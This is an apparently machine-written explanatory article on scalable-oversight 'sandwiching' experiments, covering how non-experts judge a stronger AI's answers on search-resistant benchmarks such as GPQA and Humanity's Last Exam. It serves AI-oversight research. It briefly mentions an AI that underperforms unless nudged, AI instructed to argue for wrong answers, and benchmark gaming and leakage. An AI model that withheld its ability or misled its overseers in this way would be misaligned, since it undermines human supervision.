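# Non-experts answering expert-written, search-resistant questions with AI help

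## How the experiment works and what it compares

The experiments measure how well non-experts answer specialists' questions when they can consult an AI system with more knowledge of the subject than they have. Non-experts are participants without training in the question's field, though they may be specialists in another. Specialists write the questions and supply the answer key, which participants do not see. Depending on the study, participants may consult a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that replies in ordinary prose), search the web, or do both. Ideally the questions are search-resistant, meaning that capable non-experts mostly fail them even with time and open web access.

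In one question from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a widower sells three parcels of farmland to a development company. The deed limits any later subdivision to lots of at least two acres, for single-family houses only. The participant must decide whether this restriction is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. If she has never studied property law, she may vaguely recognise one or two of these terms. She has a chat assistant that is right more often than not, and she cannot see the answer key.

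In the transcript that Bowman and colleagues published, the assistant first called the restriction a "restrictive covenant", which is not on the list. The participant cleared the conversation, asked for definitions of the listed terms, and then asked which of them fitted. The reply was a negative covenant. After clearing the conversation again, the participant pasted in the whole question with its four options and got the same reply. It was correct. But all the evidence for it came from the assistant, and an assistant with a mistaken idea of covenants could have been just as consistent. (The study departs from the ideal design in two ways: participants learned the correct answer after each question, and exam questions of this kind are fairly common on the web.)

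People now meet the same problem outside the laboratory. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe it in software, where someone with no programming background can ask an AI in plain language to build a website. Such users often lack the expertise or time to check the result. Companies that train AI face the same difficulty because they rely on people's ratings of its answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind started from the observation that quality and safety get harder to check as people give AI harder tasks. A rater who approves a convincing wrong answer trains the system to produce more answers like it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that people most want AI's help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet they need that judgement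 to know whether the help is any good.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight usually refers to methods for reliably supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems outperform their supervisors. The supervision may be labels that mark answers right or wrong, reward signals that steer a model's training, or written criticism. Bowman and colleagues require that it stay effective after models pass human level. Such methods are hard to study because if an AI outperforms every person at a task, nobody can check the supervisor's work.

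Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into a research programme. Experimenters choose a task that the AI does better than typical people but worse than experts, so that its ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts work with the AI and try to get reliable performance out of it. They understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do the task or check the AI's attempt at it. The AI has most or all of what the task requires but does not apply it reliably when simply asked. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result.

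Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of outdated and debunked material. They ask whether a group of people with no clinical training could get the model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. The group might ask each question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians could then judge whether this worked.

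A full programme of this kind has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get the AI to perform reliably, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then check whether the non-experts were right by comparing the result with what the AI does under the experts' own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do. The long-term aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without experts to check the result afterwards.

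During the inner loop, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The web is full of experts' writing, so a study that lets participants search it is looser than the strict design. This matters less when the questions are search-resistant, because participants can then find background on the web but no ready answer.

Most experiments also make two simplifications described by Bowman and colleagues. The first is to keep the model fixed. The original proposal let the non-experts retrain the AI or look inside it, but in the simplified version they can only talk to it. This rules out many possible methods, but a success still counts for nearly as much, because people who can reliably get correct answers from a fixed model have solved the practical problem for that task. The second simplification is to replace live experts with an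 existing answer key. This makes scoring cheap and quick, but it restricts the research to questions with one agreed answer. Without live experts, researchers also can't measure how well the AI could have performed under expert supervision.

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to play the non-expert and an AI judge to score the results against lists of requirements. They also ran smaller checks with real people. This setup makes it easy to run many trials, but the answers in this field depend on how people behave, so a simulated user can stand in for a person only to the extent that someone has checked that the two behave alike.

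An answer key also can't show why an AI got a question wrong. Bowman and colleagues call a system misaligned if it performs poorly when asked plainly but would perform well after a modest intervention, such as some further training on good examples. A wrong answer may reflect that kind of failure, or the AI may just not know the answer.

### The four scores

The experiment compares four scores. Unaided accuracy is the share of questions that non-experts answer correctly without AI. AI-alone accuracy is the share the AI answers correctly when asked directly, which is also the score a person would get by always copying it. Assisted accuracy is the share that non-experts answer correctly with the AI's help. Expert accuracy is the level that successful supervision should approach.

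Each comparison depends on choices that a reader can easily miss. People working without AI are a stronger comparison when they can use a web browser than when they work from memory. The AI's own score depends on how the experimenters prompt it. In Bowman and colleagues' study, more elaborate prompting raised that score from 57% to 66% on exam questions, so a plainly prompted AI is easier for a team to beat. Experimenters also often take the expert score from other sources. Bowman and colleagues used published estimates, and the one for exam questions was a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve.

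The MIT Sloan School of Management uses "augmentation" to mean that people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy", more commonly called complementarity, to mean that they do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. Augmentation shows that the AI is useful. But sandwiching requires an AI that is better than the people, so anyone can achieve augmentation by copying its answers. Only a score above the AI's own shows that the person's judgement added something.

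In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people did better with AI help than without it but worse than the AI alone, a result called augmentation without complementarity. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants were not allowed to use outside sources. They knew that the AI was usually right, and its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. They scored 55% before talking to the AI, where guessing would give 50%, and 71% afterwards. Copying the AI's direct answers would have given them 75%.

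This is a common outcome. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, it found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the 2022 and 2023 studies on their own showed no overall effect. The combination typically beat both when the people were better than the AI, and typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Sandwiching experiments fall into the second group because they deliberately use an AI that is better than its users.

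### Splitting the score by whether the AI is right

Why would a person who thinks about the answers do worse than one who copies them? The reason becomes clear on separating the questions that the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Let *p* be AI-alone accuracy. Let *a* be people's accuracy on the questions where the AI is right, and *b* their accuracy on the questions where it is wrong. The AI is right on a share *p* of the questions and wrong on the remaining 1 − *p*, so

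assisted accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

A person who always copies has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and scores exactly *p*. To beat the AI, a person needs *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* to exceed *p*, which rearranges to

(1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·(1 − *a*)

The AI's errors that the person corrects are on the left, and the AI's correct answers that the person rejects are on the right.

Suppose, for example, that the AI is right 75% of the time, and a participant answers 200 questions with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.20. The AI is right on 150 questions, and the participant keeps 135 of those answers and changes the other 15 to wrong ones. The AI is wrong on 50 questions, and the participant corrects 10 of those. The participant gets 145 out of 200 right, or 0.725, slightly below the 0.75 they would have scored by copying the AI. Assuming two options per question, the participant was twice as likely to depart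 from the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, but still scored lower than the AI because it gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

That ratio, *p*/(1 − *p*), sets the price of scepticism, and it rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI-alone accuracy (*p*) | Points of *b* needed to offset one point lost on *a* | Value that *b* must exceed if *a* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
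| 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | out of reach |

Someone who wrongly rejects one good answer in ten cannot beat an AI that is right 95% of the time, even by catching all its errors. Experimenters can partly control *p* by choosing the questions, as Recchia and colleagues did. In some experiments, the AI is instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Copying it is then no more accurate than a coin toss, and rejecting one good answer in ten lowers the score no more than accepting one bad answer in ten. This makes it easier to measure how people handle wrong answers, but it removes the temptation to trust an AI that is usually right.

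In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) worked out the same relationship for decisions with two options. They show that a person who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones cannot expect to beat an AI that is better than chance. Such a person follows the AI at the same rate *f* whether it is right or wrong, so *a* = *f* and *b* = 1 − *f*. If the AI is 70% accurate and the person follows it 70% of the time, expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Expected accuracy rises the more often the person follows the AI, so they do best by following it every time.

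This gives a quick check on any two-option result. If *a* + *b* equals 1, participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and the further the sum rises above 1, the better they could. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had answered wrongly, so *b* was about 0.38, and the overall score of 71% implies an *a* of about 0.82. The sum is 1.20, so they could tell good answers from bad to some extent. At that value of *a*, though, they would have needed a *b* above 0.5 to match the score from copying the AI's answers.

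The overall score can also rise while this ability stays the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings in the pool. The task is easier than those this field studies, since the participants had experience of used cars, but three automotive experts set the answer key. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 61.8%. Others who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations, scored 66.9%.

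The fuller display made people agree with the AI more, which helps when the AI is usually right. The result looks like better judgement, but *a* rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while *b* fell from 0.44 to 0.35, so their sum hardly changed. All the participants had AI advice, so there is no unaided score for comparison.

The two numbers can rise together. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, explanations from a language model were associated with both the highest agreement with correct answers and the highest recovery from wrong ones. It recommends reporting the two numbers separately. A study that gives only the overall score omits them, though they are what a reader most needs.

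### Deference, over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Under-reliance is 1 − *a*, because anyone who rejects a correct answer ends up with a wrong one. Over-reliance is 1 − *b* when there are two options. With four options, 1 − *b* overstates over-reliance, because a person may rightly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.

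Other researchers count differently, and their rates are not interchangeable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts how often the person switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves the term over-reliance for people who abandon a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. By that definition, a layperson who replaces a wrong guess with the AI's different wrong answer has not over-relied. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to a whole set of decisions in which a person follows the AI more often than the AI is right.

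Deference is harder to observe. It means adopting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right, but someone who already knew the answer and someone who copied it give the same final answer. Many experimenters therefore ask participants to answer before the AI does, then check whether they change their answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that this method cannot show whether participants relied on the AI when their first answer already matched its answer. Asking first may also change the result, since people can become attached to their initial guess, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions do not include this step.

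In open conversation, even the AI's answer can vary. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which a participant was right although the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had supported the correct answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later. Those cases raise *b*, but the participant may simply have accepted the AI's answer in that conversation.

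Complementarity can arise without anyone judging the AI's answers. Participants could answer for themselves whenever they know the answer and copy the AI otherwise. If they know a share *k* of the answers, and know them equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, then *a* = 1 and *b* = *k*. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 0.20, they score 0.80, above the AI and far above their own unaided level, without detecting a single flaw in what the AI told them. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy partly explains why Bowman and colleagues' participants outscored their AI on exam questions. The strategy stops helping once the AI can correctly answer nearly every question its users can. An experiment on how people judge an AI's answers therefore needs questions that participants can rarely answer from their own knowledge (*k* close to zero) and cannot simply look up.

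## Questions that a web search does not answer

The best-known set of such questions is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues presented in 2024. "Google-proof" means roughly the same as search-resistant. The questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four options.

### How specialists wrote and tested GPQA

A specialist in one of the three sciences wrote each question and its answer. Other specialists in the same field then answered the question without seeing the key and commented on it, and the writer revised it. Finally, skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with open access to the web. A physicist, for instance, might get a question about organic chemistry.

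The specialists' attempts test the answer key, which the researchers who run such a project usually can't check themselves. The researchers' best evidence that a key is right is that independent specialists arrive at the same answer. The outsiders' attempts test how difficult the questions are. Because the outsiders were highly skilled, their failures are hard to attribute to not knowing how to search or read a technical page.

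*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for GPQA, a set of 448 questions. The non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, where blind guessing would give 25%. Specialists who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they acknowledged in retrospect.

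The 34% is the accuracy people reached with web access and half an hour, but no AI help. A later experiment that provides an AI assistant can use it as a baseline if its participants have comparable skill and time.

The specialists scored only 65% in their own field partly through carelessness, as the higher figure of 74% suggests, but the answer key may also be wrong in places. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later check of 198 of the questions, in which experts marked seven as unreliable. One of the original validators had already doubted the answer to several of the seven. That is only 3.5% of the questions checked, but a faulty key distorts any study of trust in AI. If the AI gives the keyed answer and a participant rejects it for a good reason, she is scored as under-relying on the AI.

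### Correcting for guessing

A score of 34% might suggest that the non-experts knew about a third of the answers. They knew far fewer, because anyone who guesses among four options gets a quarter right. Let *s* be the score, *c* the score from blind guessing, and *k* the share of questions to which people know or have found the answer. They get all of those right and guess on the remaining 1 − *k*, so

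*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)·*c*

which rearranges to

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For GPQA's non-experts, this formula gives (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12, meaning that they found about 12% of the answers with the web and half an hour per question. For the specialists it gives 53%, or 65% if we use their score of 74%. By this measure, the specialists knew more than four times as many answers as the non-experts, although their raw score was only about twice as high.

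The correction matters most when two question sets have different numbers of options. In a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues on law, surgery and Lojban, ten people with web access but no AI scored 73% on two-option questions. That is higher than the specialists' 65% on GPQA, but guessing would give 50%, so *k* is about 46%.

With only two options, any error in the score produces an error twice as large in *k*. The ten people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%, which puts *k* between 29% and 63%. Even the low end of that range is more than twice the figure for GPQA's non-experts, so the law, surgery and Lojban questions were a good deal less search-resistant than GPQA's.

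The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but they often know enough to rule out an option or two. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options, and then guesses, scores 50% and gets a *k* of 33% without knowing any of the answers. A tempting wrong option has the opposite effect and can push a score below chance, which makes *k* negative. The correction is therefore better for comparing question sets than for estimating how many answers people know.

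Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, giving questions from nine sources to 420 laypeople recruited online. Because the participants could use AI tools as well as the web, their scores are not strictly unaided. But they all worked under the same rules, so their scores can be used to rank the question sets. Humanity's Last Exam, in the last row of the table, is a collection of very hard academic questions described later.

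| Questions | Who answered, and with what | Score | Score from guessing | Estimated *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | Laypeople, web and AI tools | 79.8% | About 0 | 80% |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up, often several in a chain) | Laypeople, web and AI tools | 58.5% | About 0 | 59% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | Ten freelancers, web only | 73% | 50% | 46% |
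| GPQA Diamond (198 selected GPQA questions) | Laypeople, web and AI tools | 38.3% | 25% | 18% |
| GPQA | Skilled people from other fields, web | 34% | 25% | 12% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Laypeople, web and AI tools | 9.5% | Up to 5% | 5–10% |

The top rows show that obscurity alone does not make a question search-resistant. One FACTS Search question asks for the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. Few people could answer it from memory, but a single search will usually find the answer. In a test without web access, this question would look as hard as one from GPQA.

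### The Diamond subset and its selection effect

Most later work uses GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that a question qualified if both specialist validators answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. This rule suits studies of non-experts because it favours questions with correct answer keys and a large gap between specialists and outsiders. But the original non-experts' score on the subset is low because the questions were chosen for their wrong answers.

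A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that three non-experts try each question, that all the questions are equally hard, and that each person has a 34% chance of being right. All three are wrong on 0.66³, or about 29%, of the questions. Exactly one is right on 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or about 44%. Keeping only these two groups leaves 73% of the questions, on which the three people score (0.44 / 3) / 0.73, or about 20%. The selected questions are no harder than the others, so three new people with the same ability would score 34% on them.

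Questions differ in difficulty, so the rule also picks out some that are truly harder. New participants of similar ability should therefore score between the original group's result on the subset and its 34% on the full set. The specialists' results are biased upward because a question qualified only if both validators answered it correctly, so new specialists would probably do worse than those two did.

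The laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study were new participants, but they scored higher than the selection effect predicts. Individually they got 38.3% of the Diamond questions right, and the majority answer among three of them was right on 44.3%. Across all the question sets they averaged about three minutes per question, a tenth of the time that GPQA's original non-experts took. The selection effect can explain why new participants do better on the Diamond subset than the original ones did, but not why laypeople working this quickly beat the 34% that skilled scientists scored on the full set.

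One likely reason is that participants could consult AI. Xu and colleagues told them not to rely on it exclusively and disabled copying and pasting, but they could still retype questions into a chatbot. Retyping a small share of the questions would have been enough to explain the result. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.2% of the same questions right. If participants had taken 30% of their answers from a chatbot that accurate and guessed the rest at random, they would have averaged 38%.

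The other caveat is that an oversight in preparing the data put the correct answer first in every GPQA question. Participants picked the first option 38.2% of the time on these questions and 20.9% of the time on other multiple-choice sets. The 38.2% is also their accuracy on GPQA, so it is not separate evidence that the ordering biased them, though Xu and colleagues took the difference as a sign that it had. On the other sets, participants showed no preference for the first option.

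A participant who noticed the pattern could have exploited it, but few had much chance to, because the 420 participants gave only 513 answers to GPQA questions, an average of about 1.2 each. Access to AI is therefore the more serious of the two problems. A smaller problem is that Xu and colleagues used only 146 of the 198 questions. They dropped those with complicated formulas or tables, which may have been harder than average for laypeople. For these reasons, 38.3% is a poor estimate of what laypeople can do on GPQA Diamond with the web alone.

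### Other ways to make a question hard to search

GPQA's method is expensive because each question requires several specialists, followed by hours of work from skilled outsiders. Other projects have looked for cheaper ways to produce search-resistant questions.

Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam relies on rules for contributors and on a filter made of AI models. The rules require each question to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and "non-searchable". It must be original or combine published information in a non-trivial way, and it may draw on unpublished research. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

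Contributors first tried their questions on several leading language models. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve these questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection in a second round. The public set has 2,500 questions.

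The questions are also hard to answer by guessing. Only 24% are multiple choice, and those have at least five options, so blind guessing adds no more than about five points to a score. If a model picked the right option through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding options. Making guessing harder lowers *c* in the formula above and brings the raw score closer to *k*.

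GPQA's creators had skilled outsiders try each question with a browser, but the organisers did not. Questions had to be "non-searchable" to be accepted, and contributors and reviewers judged this for themselves. Xu and colleagues' laypeople scored 9.5% on a sample of the questions, which suggests that those judgements were mostly right, although the laypeople spent only a few minutes per question.

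The filter also creates a selection effect on the AI models' scores. Because the organisers discarded questions that models could answer, the models available at the time scored very low on the rest. GPT-4o, for example, got 2.7%. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors say that the low scores are partly by design. Anyone running a sandwiching experiment on these questions then would have had an AI that was nearly always wrong.

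Recchia and colleagues disguised legal and surgical questions from published study materials. They kept one right and one wrong option for each, changed the wording, and added irrelevant details. Specialists checked that each question still had a clear answer, and the researchers confirmed that a Google search for the new version did not bring up the original.

People can't find the answer to a search-resistant question by pasting it into a search engine, but they can still look up the relevant law or surgery. People with no web access scored 55% on similar two-option questions in the same researchers' first experiment, which gives a *k* of about 10%. The ten people with web access had a *k* of about 46%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in other ways, including how much time they had, but it suggests that searching helped a good deal even when people couldn't find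 the original question online.

An invented language such as Lojban seems a more promising source, since very few people speak it and an expert can write any number of new sentences in it. For Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, one expert wrote the Lojban items and another validated them. In one item, participants chose between two translations of the sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed only in whether they used the word *klaku* or *krixa*.

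No web page contained that question, but when one participant typed the two words into Google, the first result was a Lojban dictionary that defines *krixa* as crying out or yelling. Anyone who reads that definition can choose the other option without knowing the language. A newly worded question is not search-resistant if answering it depends on one fact that a reference work supplies. Questions are more likely to resist search when the solver has to combine several pieces of specialist knowledge, but only a trial with real people can show whether they do.

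A more certain way to make questions hard is to withhold the information needed to answer them. In a second task in Bowman and colleagues' study, participants answered questions about a story that they could not read in full. Searching and general knowledge could not replace the missing text. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues doubt that success on such tasks carries over to harder real-world problems. Someone who lacks a passage could easily check the AI's answer once she had it, but someone without training in chemistry could have every relevant page open and still be unable to tell whether the AI is right.

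### What happens once the questions are online

Non-experts with web access scored 34% on GPQA before its questions became public. Once someone posts a question online with its answer, a participant may find both in a single search, and the question is no longer search-resistant. The same can happen to a disguised question if someone publishes the disguised version.

Leaks also affect the AI. Language models learn from web text, so their training data may include a public question and its answer. The model may then recall the answer without being able to work it out, which inflates AI-alone accuracy. Recall may also change what participants see, because an explanation written to fit a recalled answer could differ from one the model used to reach its answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini's training data may have included their questions.

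Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions to detect leakage, which would show up as a much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones. It also lists separately the models released after the questions became public, because their developers had access to the questions. One of these, GPT-5, scored 25.3%, while the best earlier model scored 8.5%. The gap may reflect real progress, leakage and the end of the selection effect, and the public scores alone can't separate the three.

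The best models now answer nearly all of GPQA Diamond correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% when the set came out. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in early September 2026, reports 96.0% for that model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A score of 96% means about eight wrong answers out of 198, roughly as many as the seven questions whose answer keys the experts in *FindTheFlaws* considered unreliable. At this level, a difference between two models may come from errors in the answer key.

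Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, removed GPQA Diamond from its main index on 4 September 2026 because scores were too close to the top to tell models apart. It also doubled the weight of private questions to 40% to make the index harder for companies to game.

Models still have more room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. In the same announcement, OpenAI lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models could use tools, which typically include web search, so these scores are not directly comparable with the single-digit results from the launch. The organisers intended the "non-searchable" rule to prevent anyone from answering the questions quickly by looking them up, but an AI system that can read many pages and reason about them is doing something closer to research.

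## Conversation with a chatbot

The simplest way to help a non-expert is to give her a chatbot she can question freely. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, in the first experiment built on the sandwiching design. Participants using the AI scored higher than either the participants or the AI alone. Most later experiments with stronger chatbots have not repeated that result, and the transcripts suggest several reasons.

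### The first sandwiching experiment

The chatbot was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers worked, had trained it to be a helpful assistant using people's ratings. Participants used it to answer two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large collection of questions, mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The QuALITY questions are about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each of these, too little to read the story, but the chatbot had the full text.

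Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers kept the results of four people per set. On MMLU the question did not appear in the chat automatically, so participants decided what to tell the assistant. They could also reset the chat, which erased the assistant's record of the conversation but left it on the participant's screen. They stated their confidence in each answer.

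| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| AI alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with AI, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with AI, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The weighted vote gives more influence to more confident people. For the best prompting, the researchers had the AI write out its reasoning 20 times and used the version that a second model rated highest. On MMLU, they also showed it five sample questions with the correct answers, which gave it a little of the expert help that strict sandwiching rules out. The participants therefore had a fairly strong AI score to beat, and all of them beat it, scoring at least 71% with the assistant.

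The lead over the AI was about ten points on both sets. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain because it was measured with 100 questions and four people. The margin of error on the assisted MMLU score is about four points either way if the four people's answers were unrelated, and about eight if they tended to get the same questions right.

On MMLU, combining four people's answers by vote removed about a fifth of their errors when they worked without the AI, but only about a tenth when they had it. The difference could be chance, but a plausible reason is that people who ask the same AI about the same fact tend to get the same wrong answer, which a vote can't correct.

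The MMLU result also fits the sandwiching design less well than it seems to, because the design assumes that the AI is better than the non-experts. When asked the questions plainly, the AI scored exactly the same as they did, and their vote without AI help matched its score with the best prompting. Two equally good partners who know different things can easily do better together than alone, even if neither can judge the other's work.

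### How participants questioned the assistant

Conversations about MMLU questions averaged about two resets and eleven messages, counting both sides. The participants shared notes on what worked. They came to trust the assistant's statements of fact but not its long chains of reasoning, and they trusted its arithmetic least.

Many participants began by asking for facts and definitions, and only later asked for help with the full question. One explained that this kept her from being "primed into believing false answers". Once the assistant has argued for an option, its later answers tend to support that option, and the participant reads them with that option in mind. Definitions she collects beforehand are less likely to favor one option.

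Another tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat after each one. The assistant tended not to contradict itself within a conversation, so without resets an early mistake could shape all its later replies. If it called two options true, or none, the participant knew that at least one reply was wrong. One participant also found that true-or-false questions kept the assistant from inventing plausible background to support its answer.

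Participants also asked the assistant to work through a problem step by step, which let them see where a calculation went wrong. The assistant readily accepted corrections. This helped when a participant had spotted a real error, but participants could just as easily get the assistant to agree with a mistaken theory.

All these tactics depend on spotting inconsistency, so they can fail when an AI is consistently wrong. One question in the published transcripts asks which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The keyed answer is authoritarian leadership. The participant first asked for background, then tested two of the options as true-or-false statements in fresh chats. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership and said that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. It then rejected authoritarian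 leadership in favour of leaders who involved their followers in decisions. The replies differed on which style came last, laissez-faire in one and authoritarian in the other, but both favoured democratic leadership, and the participant chose it.

On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant's claims against the story, whereas on MMLU they had no text to consult. They asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for the quotation. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

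The notes record what participants found useful, but the researchers did not assign some people to use a tactic and others to avoid it, so the experiment can't show how much any tactic added to the score.

### Departures from the strict design

Participants had no web access when they worked without the AI, so the 18-point gain on MMLU is measured against what they could remember. A search engine might have supplied much of that gain.

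Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could see which tactics worked and try others, but real supervisors of an AI get no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues found little sign of learning, with accuracy rising on average by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But this comparison would miss anything participants learned early on, and a dozen answers may be enough for someone to learn that the assistant is good at history and bad at arithmetic.

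The third departure is that the researchers removed one of the five participants' results from each question set. Without the AI, the person removed from MMLU scored 84%, against an average of 57% for the rest, and the person removed from QuALITY scored 89%, against 49%. Both also beat the AI's best score. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They had a reason to leave these two out, because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the AI. With the removed participant included, the unaided MMLU average would have been about 63%. The researchers acknowledge that removing the two also made it harder to see cases where the AI fails to help.

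All participants answered the assisted questions first, so any general improvement with practice would have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes gave wrong answers with great confidence.

### Did the questioning help?

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations, along with those from a replication that the original team supplied. On MMLU, the longer conversations ended in fewer correct answers, whereas one might expect more if careful questioning had produced the high scores.

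| MMLU conversations | Original data | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's messages before a correct answer (average) | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Participant's messages before a wrong answer (average) | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Change in the odds of a correct answer with each extra message | −7% | −15% |

Suppose a participant who is right 75% of the time sends five more messages than usual. By these odds, her expected accuracy would be about 68% in the original data and about 57% in the replication. In both datasets, participants who reset the chat at least once were also less likely to answer correctly. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

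Recchia and colleagues would expect this pattern if participants answered on their own when they could and otherwise copied the AI, since neither takes much conversation.

The scores fit this explanation closely. A score of 57.2% on four-option questions, corrected for guessing, means that participants knew about 43% of the answers. If they had answered those themselves and copied the rest from an AI that was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The agreement is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people knew the answer equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Questions that are easy for people are probably easy for the AI too, which would lower the predicted score and leave some room for questioning the AI to have helped. On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, below the actual 76.8%. The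 gap is within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect if checking quotations helped.

Question difficulty could explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers, because hard questions are more likely to be answered wrongly and give participants more reason to keep asking. The link therefore does not show that questioning did harm. Cross-examining the chatbot could have raised accuracy on the hardest questions and still left it below the accuracy on easy ones. The link could also come from differences between people, if the less knowledgeable participants wrote more. There were only four participants, so one talkative person who did badly would make a difference, yet the statistical tests treated the 400 or so answers as independent. A fairer test would compare long and short conversations about the same question, or assign their length at random.

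Simple copying doesn't fully describe what participants did, either. Copying takes one message, but they sent an average of four or five even when they ended up right, so many of them evidently questioned the assistant at some length before accepting its answer. Still, the reanalysis shows that the high MMLU score is weak evidence that people can judge an AI's answers, because another explanation accounts for it about as well.

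### A test with questions people rarely know

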